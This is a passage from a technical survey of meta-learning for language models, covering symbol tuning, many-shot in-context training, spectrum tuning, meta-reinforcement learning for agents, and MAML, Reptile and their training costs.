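| What the prompt offers besides the pairs | 8 billion weights | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and meaningful labels | 63.9 → 57.6 | 74.3 → 75.5 | 82.2 → 84.4 |
| Meaningful labels only | 61.6 → 54.3 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 77.4 → 78.8 |
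| Instruction only | 42.4 → 58.2 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 |
| Neither | 44.2 → 52.8 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

The large gains are all in the bottom two rows, where the labels are meaningless. Before symbol tuning, the smallest model was at chance on these prompts, even with an instruction describing the task. After tuning, it slightly outperformed the untuned model with 62 billion weights.

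After symbol tuning, the larger models scored only one or two points higher on ordinary prompts with sensible labels. Wei and colleagues used at most 100 test examples per dataset, so gains that small could be due to chance. The smallest model lost 6 to 7 points, and the researchers suggest that it overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge.

The 11 datasets cover topics such as hate speech, stance in tweets and whether a sentence is subjective. These datasets are new, but they are all classification tasks, like the tuning data. The researchers ran a harder test on two sets of puzzles, where the model writes out an answer instead of choosing a label. The tuning data contained no such puzzles. In one set, the model sees four pairs of number lists and must work out the operation that connects the lists in each pair, such as removing the last element. In the other, it must work out an operation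 on strings of 0s and 1s, such as swapping the 0s and 1s.

Symbol tuning raised accuracy on the list puzzles by 18.2 points for the smallest model, 11.1 for the 62-billion-parameter model and 3.6 for the largest. On the binary strings, the same models gained 15.3, 15.3 and 4.7 points. This is good evidence that the models learned something general about inferring rules. But the list puzzles were the twenty that people find easiest, and the largest model gained the least on both tasks, so a strong model may already have most of this skill.

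Another test flipped the labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" in both the examples and the answer key. Instruction-tuned models scored far below chance because they kept giving the usual answer. Symbol tuning raised their scores by 26.5 to 34.0 points, but only to about chance on average, so the models no longer consistently gave the usual answer but still did not reliably follow the examples.

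Symbol tuning needs a fixed set of labels to replace. Wei and colleagues leave open how to apply it to summaries or other tasks in which the model writes freely.

### Scoring every answer in a long prompt

MetaICL was wasteful because it computed its loss on only one answer per prompt. A transformer makes all its next-token predictions in a single pass, so a prompt with 200 solved examples can train it on 200 answers. It predicts the first answer with no earlier examples, the second with one, and the last with 199.

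In *You Only Fine-tune Once*, He, Peng and colleagues (2025) filled a 32,000-token context with as many examples of one task as would fit, from about 20 to 1,500 depending on their length. They computed the loss on every answer but not on the inputs. When they included the inputs in the loss, as in ordinary pretraining, the results were worse. Unlike Bornschein and colleagues, who also computed the loss on every answer, He and colleagues trained only once, on about 30 datasets, and then relied on the prompt to adapt the model to new datasets.

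By one estimate, training takes 2.2 billion tokens when every answer in a prompt is scored, compared with 237 billion when only the last answer is scored and each number of examples needs a separate prompt. This comparison overstates the savings, since nobody would need a separate prompt for every possible number of examples. Still, scoring every answer makes training on very long prompts practical.

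The base model was Mistral 7B, trained with LoRA. He and colleagues tested it on 14 other datasets of the same broad types as the training data. The table shows accuracy in percent on four groups of these datasets, with each model given the number of examples that worked best for it. The task in Clinc and Banking77 is to identify which of 151 or 77 intentions, respectively, a customer's message expresses.

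| Training | Clinc | Banking77 | NLI (4 datasets) | Question answering (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 55.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| No examples in the training prompt | 88.6 | 84.0 | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Five examples, every answer scored | 96.1 | 87.2 | 83.9 | 82.2 |
| Many examples, last answer scored | 96.8 | 88.4 | 85.5 | 84.0 |
| Many examples, every answer scored | 97.5 | 89.8 | 86.8 | 84.5 |
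| Separate fine-tuning on each test dataset | 97.8 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 85.2 |

The second row is the multi-task control, which also gets examples at test time. On Banking77, the control gained 28 points over the raw model and the best version gained 34, so meta-training added six. It added between three and nine points on the other three groups. The study's most practical result is that nearly all the scores in the fifth row are within a point and a half of a model fine-tuned for each dataset.

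Long prompts improved accuracy more than scoring every answer did. Going from five examples to many raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points. Scoring every answer in a long prompt, instead of only the last, raised it by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

To test transfer to new types of task, the researchers removed every dataset of the tested type from training. With no classification in training, the many-example model scored 88.0 on Banking77 and the multi-task control scored 83.5. On question answering, they scored 81.8 and 80.4, and the raw model scored 80.1. On summarisation, the many-example model beat the control but scored slightly below the raw model, 29.6 against 30.1 on a measure of overlap with a reference summary. The skill therefore transfers to new types of task, but the gains are uneven and often small.

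These gains also depended on having many examples at test time. With only five, the same models scored 38.8 on Banking77, against 38.7 for the raw model. They beat the raw model by six points on language inference but did worse on question answering and grade-school mathematics. When training included no classification tasks, the method overtook the raw model on the two intention datasets only at around 200 examples.

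Long prompts can also help models that have had no such training. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights on Banking77. Accuracy rose until the prompt held about 50 to 70 examples per class, or roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in all. Reordering the examples changed accuracy by 2 to 3 points, about as much as He and colleagues gained from long training prompts. A Llama model with 70 billion weights did better than the smaller one with few examples, but the smaller one caught up as the prompt grew. Translation, where the model writes freely, improved only slightly.

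Upasani et al. also found that the choice of examples mattered. Taking an equal number of examples from every class did worse than drawing from the whole dataset, and their best setting used 77 examples selected for similarity to the query. He et al. balanced their classification prompts by class. A better selection might therefore have raised their raw model's score and reduced the benefit of meta-training, though it might have raised the meta-trained model's score too.

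### Matching a distribution of answers

In the tasks so far, each query has one right answer, but many real requests have several reasonable ones. If the examples are one person's answers to a survey, the best prediction for the next question may be 70% "agree" and 30% "disagree". In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) call the ability to adjust to such information in-context steerability, and distinguish it from using examples to bring out something the model already knows, as in sentiment classification.

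They first checked whether the companies' own instruction tuning had damaged this ability by comparing pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 8 to 14 billion weights on tasks such as predicting individual people's opinions. The instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons on tasks with a fixed set of answers, and more accurate in seven. On eight standard tests of knowledge and ability, the same tuning helped in 8 of 24 comparisons and hurt in two. The researchers suggest several explanations, including that instruction tuning gives models strong expectations that a few examples can't override.

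Spectrum tuning is meant to restore the ability by training on a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, including opinion surveys, preferences between chatbot replies, poems in a given form and draws from random distributions. Each training sequence has a description of the task followed by examples in random order, and the loss covers every output. The researchers leave out the description one time in five, and then they don't score the first output, because the model has nothing to predict it from.

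The ordinary loss is enough to teach the model to match a distribution. Suppose 70% of the people in some group answer "agree". If the model gives "agree" a probability of 0.7, its average loss is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.61.$$

If the model gives "agree" a probability of 0.99, its average loss is about 1.39, because each of the 30% who disagree adds a large loss. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true shares. The researchers train for a single pass through the data because the model could begin to memorise particular answers with more passes.

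On held-out multiple-choice tasks, the spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than the pretrained ones in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy was significantly better in three, worse in two and about the same in ten. For example, on the World Values Survey, with up to 21 of a person's earlier answers in the prompt, the Gemma model's loss fell from 1.50 to 1.36, while its accuracy rose only from 42.1% to 42.6%. The instruction-tuned Gemma had a loss of 4.10 and an accuracy of 40.4%, so it often gave high probability to wrong answers. On tasks where the model writes text, the spectrum-tuned models mostly matched the pretrained ones.

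Sorensen and colleagues split the collection by source rather than by task type, so the test tasks came from data sources not used in training. Their results show that the method works on new datasets but are weaker evidence that it works on new types of task. The main comparisons are with the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of each model. They include no multi-task control, so they don't show how much of the gain came from having examples in the training prompts.

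### Learning from earlier attempts

In all these methods, the support examples come from outside the model. An agent, a model that acts in an environment over many steps, can produce its own by trying a task, failing and trying again. It must therefore learn both to use the information in its context and to gather useful information through its actions.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded actions more likely, doesn't teach an agent to use one attempt to do better on the next. It rewards each attempt separately, so a failed attempt gets no reward even if it reveals how to succeed next time. Meta-reinforcement learning treats several attempts at one task as a single training sequence. The attempts form the inner loop, in which the weights stay fixed and only the context grows.

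Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the idea to language models in a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts at a task. After a failure, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and a plan, and both the record of the attempt and the reflection go into the context for the next one. A success ends the sequence. The return for an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

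$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)},$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from that step to the end of the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole reward of a later attempt, $N$ is the number of attempts and $\gamma$ is a discount, normally 0.6.

Suppose an agent fails twice and then earns a reward of 1 on its third attempt. If we ignore discounting within attempts, the actions in the first attempt get 0.36 and those in the second get 0.6. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the actions in both failed attempts would get nothing. An agent that succeeds immediately gets 1, so it still has an incentive to succeed early. The reflections are also trained, and their reward comes from the attempt that follows.

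The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, on Minesweeper and on Webshop, a simulated online shop. The control was the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the same number of attempts per update. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | LaMer |
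|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 / 43.6 / 44.1 | 42.4 / 52.0 / 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 / 54.9 / 55.1 | 44.1 / 66.4 / 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 / 74.6 / 75.2 | 67.8 / 84.4 / 89.1 |

LaMer improved a lot with each extra attempt, while the control, which used ordinary training, barely improved. On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the control on the first attempt, as we would expect if it had learned to use that attempt to gather information. Ordinary training was therefore better on these two tasks when only one attempt was allowed.

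The reflections mattered more than the record of what happened. The agent solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles with only the reflections in its context and 34.8% with only the record. Keeping both was no better than the reflections alone on Sokoban, and worse on the other two tasks. Training took about twice as long as ordinary reinforcement learning because each attempt had to wait for the previous one to finish.

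Most of these tests used new puzzles from familiar games, including harder ones with more boxes or mines, where LaMer kept its lead. A more distant test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Agents trained on four kinds of chore and were tested on two others, cooling an object before putting it somewhere, and placing two objects. LaMer solved 81.0% of the cooling tasks and 50.2% of the two-object tasks, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The lead is large, but the environment was familiar, so an agent could reuse a lot of what it had learned there. Cooling an object is also much like heating one, which was among the training chores.

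An agent can do well in its training environments by memorising them, without learning how to explore. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* against another method, which was tested only on its training environments. They train their own method, ORBIT, on five games (rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack) and test it on two others, Maze and Mastermind. ORBIT gives the agent three attempts and keeps the full record in the context, without reflections. The reward is the number of successes.

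After this training, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a much stronger model in general, on the two new games. It also did far better than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and larger Qwen3 models gained more than smaller ones. This is the best evidence in this line of work that learning across attempts carries over to new types of task. Maze is the more convincing of the two games because Wordle trains nearly the same skill as Mastermind, in which the player deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess.

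*MAGE* (2026) extends the approach to games against other agents. The model plays several episodes against an opponent whose strategy stays fixed and writes reflections between episodes. It trains against a varied pool of opponents, and the reward depends only on the last episode.

These three reward rules differ in how much they penalize exploration. An agent that succeeds at every opportunity earns 1 under LaMer's rule and 3 under ORBIT's, while an agent that fails twice and then succeeds earns 0.36 and 1. MAGE's rule gives both agents the same reward. It therefore doesn't penalize an agent for using early episodes to study an opponent, which suits a setting where only the final result counts. It would be a poor choice for an agent whose early mistakes harm its user.

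The context window limits how many attempts a model can learn from in context. ORBIT's models had a window of 32,768 tokens, so Lin and colleagues stopped at three attempts per game to fit the whole history.

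## Learning a starting point for fine-tuning

Gradient-based meta-learning avoids the context window's limit by storing what the model learns in its weights. Most of its methods simplify or fix MAML's outer update, so it helps to derive that update first.

### The meta-gradient

Write $L_S(\theta)$ for the loss on a task's support examples and $L_Q(\theta)$ for the loss on its query examples. With one inner step of size $\alpha$, the adapted weights are

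$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_S(\theta).$$

By the chain rule, the meta-gradient is the derivative of $\theta'$ with respect to $\theta$, multiplied by the gradient of the query loss at $\theta'$. Differentiating the line above gives $I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_S(\theta)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2 L_S$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss. The meta-gradient is therefore

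$$\nabla_\theta L_Q(\theta') = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_S(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_Q(\theta').$$

MAML adds up these meta-gradients over a batch of tasks and moves $\theta$ a small step against the sum.

Moving the starting weights affects the adapted weights in two ways, which correspond to the two terms in the bracket. It shifts the adapted weights by the same amount, which gives the $I$. It also changes the inner step, because the support gradient is different at the new starting point, and the Hessian term accounts for that. In directions where the support loss curves sharply, the inner step pulls the weights back toward the task's solution and cancels most of the move, so the Hessian term shrinks the meta-gradient. In directions where the loss is nearly straight, almost all of the move carries through to the adapted weights.

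The Hessian term also pushes the starting weights toward values where the support and query gradients point the same way. From there, a step that improves the model's labels on the eight reviews also improves its label on the ninth.

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian would have $10^{18}$ entries, but the formula uses only its product with one vector, the query gradient. Software can compute this product by taking the dot product of the support gradient with that vector and differentiating the result, which takes one extra backward pass.

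### Several steps, and the first-order shortcut

With $k$ inner steps, the weights pass through $\theta_0 = \theta, \theta_1, \ldots, \theta_k$, and each step contributes a factor of the same form. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, write the meta-gradient as

$$\big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_S(\theta_0)\big)\big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_S(\theta_1)\big)\cdots\big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_S(\theta_{k-1})\big)\,\nabla L_Q(\theta_k).$$

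The computation runs from right to left, starting with the last inner step. It needs the weights from every step, and its memory use normally grows with the number of steps, as Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*.

First-order MAML replaces every factor with $I$, leaving only $\nabla L_Q(\theta_k)$. It adapts to the support examples, computes the query gradient at the adapted weights, and applies that gradient to the starting weights. It still differs from multi-task training, which computes the gradient at the starting weights.

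Finn and colleagues compared full and first-order MAML on MiniImagenet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each test task gave the model one or five labelled images from each of five classes and asked it to sort new images into those classes. Meta-training excluded these classes, but the photographs came from the same collection, so the tasks were only mildly new. Full MAML scored 48.7% with one image per class and 63.1% with five, while the first-order version scored 48.1% and 63.2%. The first-order version skips the extra backward pass, which made the network computation about 33% faster.

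They suggest that ignoring second derivatives hurts performance so little because their networks used ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. Such networks are nearly linear over short distances, so most second derivatives are close to zero. This explanation probably applies less well to transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear.

The shortcut did worse on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. When the model had to tell 20 characters apart from one example of each, Nichol and colleagues report 89.4% for first-order MAML and 95.8% for the full version. The 95.8% comes from the original MAML paper and may be too high. *How to train your MAML* (Antoniou, Edwards and Storkey, 2018) reports only 91.3% from rerunning full MAML on this test, and cites another group that had trouble reproducing it.

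### Reptile

Nichol and colleagues also introduced a simpler method, Reptile. It samples a task, runs $k$ ordinary training steps on it, and moves the starting weights part of the way toward the result:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\theta_k - \theta).$$

Reptile needs no second derivatives, no record of the optimization path and no separate query examples, so it can take many inner steps. On MiniImagenet, it took 8 steps per task in training and 50 at test time. Its modest computing needs also allowed Zhang and colleagues to run it with LoRA on a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

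With $k = 1$, Reptile is just multi-task training, because the average of the single steps is a step on the average loss. With more steps, the later gradients come from partly adapted weights, and the update changes in a useful way. Nichol and colleagues show this by expanding each method's average update in powers of $\alpha$. Let $\bar g$ be the gradient of the average loss, which multi-task training follows, and let $a$ be half the gradient of the average dot product between the gradients of two batches from the same task. For MAML with one inner step and Reptile with two, the average outer gradients are approximately

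$$\text{MAML: } \bar g - 2\alpha a, \qquad \text{first-order MAML: } \bar g - \alpha a, \qquad \text{Reptile: } 2\bar g - \alpha a.$$

Moving against $\bar g$ lowers the average loss, and moving along $a$ makes learning from one batch of a task more helpful for another batch of the same task. Relative to $\bar g$, full MAML gives $a$ twice as much weight as first-order MAML and four times as much as Reptile. This relative weight grows with the number of steps. The approximation holds only when $\alpha k$ is small.

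First-order MAML needs no second derivatives to obtain its useful term because the query gradient at the adapted weights already contains it. This works only if the query examples are new to the model. When Nichol and colleagues drew the last batch from examples that the inner loop had already used, first-order MAML's accuracy fell, while Reptile and first-order MAML with fresh query examples remained accurate. They suspect that after a few steps on an example, its gradient provides little new information.

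On MiniImagenet, Reptile scored 50.0% with one image per class and 66.0% with five, slightly ahead of MAML. In that comparison, both methods classified all of a task's test images together, which lets some information pass between the images. When Reptile classified test images one at a time, its scores dropped to 47.1% and 62.7%. On the 20-character Omniglot test with one example per character, it scored 89.4%, matching first-order MAML.

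### Two tasks worked through

A model with a single weight shows how these methods differ. Take two tasks with the losses

$$L_1(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2, \qquad L_2(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\,\theta^2.$$

The best weight is 1 for task 1 and 0 for task 2, and the loss has curvature $h = 1$ for task 1 and $h = 4$ for task 2. Let $\alpha = 0.2$, and let the support and query losses be the same. One inner step multiplies the distance to a task's solution by $1 - \alpha h$, which is 0.8 for task 1 and 0.2 for task 2. The step therefore covers 20% of the distance to task 1's solution and 80% of the distance to task 2's.

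Each method settles at the $\theta$ where the two tasks' pulls balance. A task's pull is its distance from $\theta$ multiplied by a strength that depends on the method.

| Method | Strength, task 1 : task 2 | Settles at | Task 1 loss after one step | Task 2 loss after one step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task training | 1 : 4 | 0.20 | 0.205 | 0.003 | 0.208 |
| Reptile, two inner steps | 0.36 : 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.169 | 0.006 | 0.175 |
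| First-order MAML | 0.8 : 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Full MAML | 0.64 : 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.064 |

Multi-task training does not account for adaptation, so task 2's steeper loss pulls the weight close to task 2's solution. This is a poor starting point because one step would have been enough to learn task 2 from almost anywhere, and task 1's solution is still far away.

First-order MAML computes each task's gradient after the inner step, when task 2 is already mostly solved. This reduces task 2's pull on the weight from 4 to 0.8 and task 1's from 1 to 0.8, so the weight settles halfway between the two tasks' optimal values.

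Full MAML also accounts for how little the starting point matters to task 2. At $\theta = 0.8$, task 1 adapts to 0.84, where its gradient is −0.16, and task 2 adapts to 0.16, where its gradient is 0.64. First-order MAML adds these gradients to get 0.48 and moves the weight down. But moving the starting point by 0.1 moves task 1's adapted weight by 0.08 and task 2's by only 0.02. Full MAML therefore multiplies task 1's gradient by 0.8 and task 2's by 0.2, which gives −0.128 and 0.128. These cancel, so the weight stays at 0.8.

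Reptile's displacement is the sum of the gradients from its two inner steps. The first is the multi-task gradient and the second is the first-order MAML gradient, so Reptile settles between the solutions of those two methods. It ends up much closer to the multi-task solution because task 2's first gradient is so large. Reptile would settle at 0.40 with five inner steps and at 0.47 with ten. As the number of steps grows, it approaches 0.5, the midpoint between the two tasks' solutions. This fits an informal argument by Nichol and colleagues that Reptile converges toward a point close to the solutions of all tasks.

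Before adaptation, full MAML's starting point has a higher summed loss than the multi-task one, 1.30 versus 0.40. With two inner steps instead of one, full MAML's starting point would move to 0.985, almost exactly task 1's solution, because two steps nearly solve task 2 from any nearby point.

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, prove a general version of this result for linear regression. They call a task hard if gradient descent converges on it slowly, so task 1 is the hard one. MAML gains a lot over multi-task training followed by the same inner step only if the hard tasks are much harder than the easy ones, and their solutions are close together but far from those of the easy tasks. If the hard tasks' solutions are scattered, no starting point is close to all of them. If all tasks are equally hard, there is nothing to trade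 off, and in the example all four methods would settle at 0.5.

The example also leaves out the noise from having few support examples. A step of 0.2 suits a curvature of 4, but a small sample can make task 2 look much steeper than it is. The step then overshoots, which makes it risky to start far from task 2's solution. By the formula of Collins and colleagues, if the two tasks were regressions on one normally distributed input with ten support examples each, full MAML would settle at about 0.49 instead of 0.8. With so few examples, much of the difference between MAML and simpler methods can disappear.

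### Unstable training

MAML has a simple objective but is hard to train. Antoniou and colleagues ran the same setup with three random seeds, and two of the runs became erratic. The product formula shows one way this can happen. If the support loss has curvature $h = 15$ in some direction and $\alpha = 0.2$, each factor is −2, and five inner steps multiply that part of the query gradient by −32. If $\alpha h$ is close to 1, the factors are near zero and that part of the gradient vanishes.

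Antoniou and colleagues also attribute the problem to the network. Their four-layer image model lacked skip connections, which would have let a gradient bypass a layer, so the meta-gradient had to pass through the same layers many times. Transformers have skip connections, but these don't entirely solve the problem. When Zhang, Choshen and Andreas applied a MAML-style objective to a Llama model with 1 billion weights in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025), the gradients varied so much that the researchers had to limit the gradients' size aggressively.

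MAML++, the repaired version of MAML in "How to train your MAML", changes the training in several ways:

- The outer loss includes the query loss after every inner step, not just the last, so each step gets a direct training signal. The weight on the early steps shrinks as training proceeds.
- Training uses first-order gradients for the first 50 of its 150 epochs and switches to second-order gradients afterward. Runs trained this way had no exploding or vanishing gradients.
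- The outer loop learns a separate inner step size for each layer and each step.
- The batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals, keep separate statistics and biases for each inner step.
- The step size of the outer loop decreases gradually.

On the 20-character Omniglot test with one example per character, these changes together raised accuracy from 91.3% to 97.7%. On MiniImagenet with one image per class, they raised it from 48.3% to 52.2%, and a version with a single inner step reached 51.1%. Computing the loss after every inner step made training much steadier but alone added only 0.3 points on Omniglot. Learned step sizes alone added 4.5 points, the most of any single change.

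The single learning rate that Chen and colleagues used for both loops was therefore probably a large part of MAML's handicap against in-context tuning.

### Starting points that solve every training task

A more basic failure occurs when a single set of weights can solve all the training tasks without adapting. At those weights, the support gradient is zero, so the inner step does nothing. The query gradient is also zero, so the meta-gradient vanishes and training stops, even though the model has not learned how to adapt.

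*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) describes the memorisation problem, in which a network learns to solve its training tasks without using the support examples. Its main example is predicting how far an object has turned from a standard position. The support examples are pictures of one object labelled with their angles, which reveal its standard position. If training covers only 50 objects, a network can memorise all 50 standard positions, recognise the object in the query picture and ignore the support examples. It then fails on a new object, whose standard position it can learn only from those examples.

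Few-shot image tests normally avoid this by shuffling the labels, so that a cat is class 3 in one task and class 5 in the next. The model then can't work out the label from the query image alone. Yin and colleagues call such tasks mutually exclusive, because no single model can solve them all without support examples. Symbol tuning does the same for language models by using arbitrary labels.

To measure how much this hurt accuracy, they gave each Omniglot character a fixed label. On new characters, with 20 classes and one example of each, MAML scored 7.8%, where guessing would score 5%. With five examples per class it averaged 50.7%, but the standard deviation between runs was 22.9 points, apparently because the model had learned to adapt in some runs but not in others.

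Accuracy on the training tasks before the inner step is a more useful check for memorisation than the training loss. If it is high and accuracy on new tasks is low, the starting point has memorised the training tasks. The training loss doesn't reveal this. In the object experiment, the models that memorised reached a lower training error than the ones that used the support examples.

Yin and colleagues' remedy limits how much information the starting weights can hold. It adds random noise to the weights that the inner loop doesn't change and penalises the model for making those weights precise. Memorising every object's standard position takes more information than reading it off the support examples, so the penalty favours adaptation. With this change, accuracy on the fixed-label Omniglot test rose from 7.8% to 83.3%, and mean squared error on the 15 test objects fell from 5.39 to 2.26.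 A network trained on all the objects together and then fine-tuned on the support examples had an error of 7.33. The penalty's strength needs tuning, because if it is too strong, the weights can't do the task at all.

In-context learners can fail in the same way. The same study tested conditional neural processes, in which a network summarises the support examples and passes the summary to a predictor, without any gradient steps. Their error on new objects was 8.48, worse than MAML's, and fell to 2.89 with the penalty. Weight decay, a standard way to reduce overfitting, only reduced it to 6.86. One likely reason MAML did better is that it still runs gradient descent on the support examples at test time, even from a poor starting point. A conditional neural process takes no gradient steps, so it cannot adapt to the support examples if it has learned to ignore their summary.

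Shuffling labels is not always possible. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends medicines, where each patient is a task and the patient's history is the support set. The system can't train on randomly assigned prescriptions. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) suggests a different penalty for such cases, built from quantities that the model computes from its support examples, so that training pushes the model to use those examples.

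Most language tasks have this problem to some degree, because an instruction or familiar label words reveal the rule. If all the training tasks are like this, gradient-based meta-learning will tend to produce an ordinary multi-task model. That model may do well on new tasks that also reveal their rule, but it will have learned little about adapting to eight reviews.

### Rapid learning or reused features

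Even when MAML does adapt, the inner step may change very little. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two explanations for MAML's success. Under rapid learning, the inner loop makes large, useful changes throughout the network. Under feature reuse, the starting weights already compute features that suit the new task, and the inner loop only needs to connect them to the right labels. The final layer, or head, must change either way because the labels mean something different in each task, so the explanations differ on how much the layers below it, the body, change.

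Researchers trained a four-layer network with standard MAML on MiniImagenet, then froze the body during adaptation at test time. Accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between outputs before and after the inner loop was above 0.9 for the body and below 0.5 for the head. This pattern was already present a third of the way through training.

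This led them to an algorithm called ANIL (Almost No Inner Loop), which adapts only the head in training and testing. It matched MAML closely on MiniImagenet, at 46.7% and 61.5%, and made each training step 1.7 times as fast. When they removed the head at test time and labeled each image by its similarity to the support images, accuracy was 48.0% and 62.2%.

The experiments don't show that meta-training is unnecessary. When Raghu and colleagues trained the body in other ways and tested it with the same similarity rule, its features were worse than MAML's. With one example per class, training on all the classes at once scored 39.7%. Multi-task training scored 26.5%, below the 32.9% of a network with random weights. The multi-task result is weak evidence about language models. In these tasks the same label number stood for different classes, so multi-task training had to fit contradictory answers,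 whereas a word like "positive" keeps its meaning from one dataset to the next. MAML's advantage over all-class training is also uncertain, since Collins and colleagues cite several studies in which that kind of training produced features as good as MAML's.

Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *BOIL*, objected that reused features work only if the new tasks resemble the old ones. Their algorithm does the opposite of ANIL. It freezes the head and adapts only the body, which forces the features to change. With five examples per class on MiniImagenet, BOIL scored 66.5%, ANIL 63.0% and MAML 61.8%. The differences were larger when the test images came from another dataset:

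| Trained on → tested on (five classes, five examples each) | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImagenet → birds | 53.1 | 55.8 | 60.9 |
| Birds → cars | 41.2 | 43.1 | 47.3 |
| Cars → birds | 32.2 | 38.0 | 45.9 |
| Cars → MiniImagenet | 30.6 | 35.4 | 44.5 |

These tests use new datasets, and sometimes a very different kind of image, so they are better evidence of generalisation than the usual MiniImagenet test. *Meta-ticket* (2022) also takes them as a sign that MAML's reliance on reused features may hold it back on distant tasks. However, Oh and colleagues chose settings that suited BOIL, although they report that BOIL also wins when each method gets its own best settings. ANIL, which keeps its features fixed during adaptation, also beat MAML in all four rows, so part of BOIL's advantage may come from adapting fewer weights.

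Both sides may be right about different tasks. Raghu and colleagues studied mostly benchmark images from the same collection as the training data and say that other datasets need testing. Features learned on similar photographs fit the new classes with little change, but features learned on cars do not fit birds.

The regression results give a third explanation. The linear models in that analysis have no hidden layers and so no features to reuse, yet MAML still beats multi-task training by starting near the tasks that gradient descent learns slowly. Pretrained language models already have broadly useful features, so MAML has little to add if it mainly supplies features. It can still help if it mainly moves the starting point toward tasks that are learned slowly, but how much will depend on the mixture of tasks, and it will help little if all of them are already easy for the pretrained model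 to learn.

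## What each family costs as models and contexts grow

The image networks in the MAML experiments had four layers, while language models can have billions of weights and process thousands of tokens at a time. At that scale, gradient-based meta-learning tends to run out of memory during training, because computing the meta-gradient requires a record of the inner loop. In-context meta-training is close to ordinary fine-tuning, and much of its computation comes after training, when the model has to process the examples again for each query.

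### Memory for the inner loop

An ordinary training step keeps in memory the weights $\theta$, the optimiser's state $v$, and the activations $A$, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Adam, the usual optimiser, scales each weight's step using two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. These averages, called moments, make up $v$. After the step, the software discards $A$ and overwrites the old $\theta$ and $v$.

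A meta-gradient rules out this reuse of memory, because the backward sweep through the inner loop needs the activations of every step as well as its weights. If Adam made the steps, it also needs the moments. Software that simply keeps everything until the sweep needs it therefore uses, for $T$ inner steps, memory of order

$$O\big(T(|A| + |\theta| + |v|)\big),$$

where the bars denote size. Kemaev and colleagues give this formula and note that one inner step often fills an accelerator's memory already.

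Checkpointing reduces the bill. The software saves only $\theta$ and $v$ at the start of each inner step. When the backward sweep reaches a step, the software reloads that state, reruns the step to recreate its activations, computes the Hessian-vector product and throws the activations away. Memory falls to

$$O\big(|A| + T(|\theta| + |v|)\big),$$

and the price is running every inner step a second time. The trade is usually a good one because activations take up much more room than weights and moments.

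Software can also save fewer states and recompute more. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) needed to do this in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* for a language model that takes gradient steps as it reads. The extra recomputation grew with the logarithm of the context length, so training slowed down between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens of context, although the arithmetic per token stayed constant.

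### An estimate for 8 billion weights

Take a model with 8 billion weights stored at 2 bytes each, and let Adam make the inner steps, with two moments per weight at 4 bytes each. One saved state takes

$$8 \times 10^9 \times (2 + 4 + 4)\ \text{bytes} = 80\ \text{GB},$$

which is the entire memory of the GPUs in Kemaev and colleagues' benchmarks. Five inner steps need 400 GB, before counting any activations or the outer loop's own optimiser. Plain gradient descent in the inner loop, as in the original MAML, has no moments to save, so the five states would take 80 GB.

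LoRA nearly eliminates the extra memory needed to save the inner loop's state at each step. If the inner loop changes only 20 million LoRA weights, the other 8 billion weights stay frozen, and one 16 GB copy of them is enough for every step. Each saved state takes 200 MB, so five take 1 GB.

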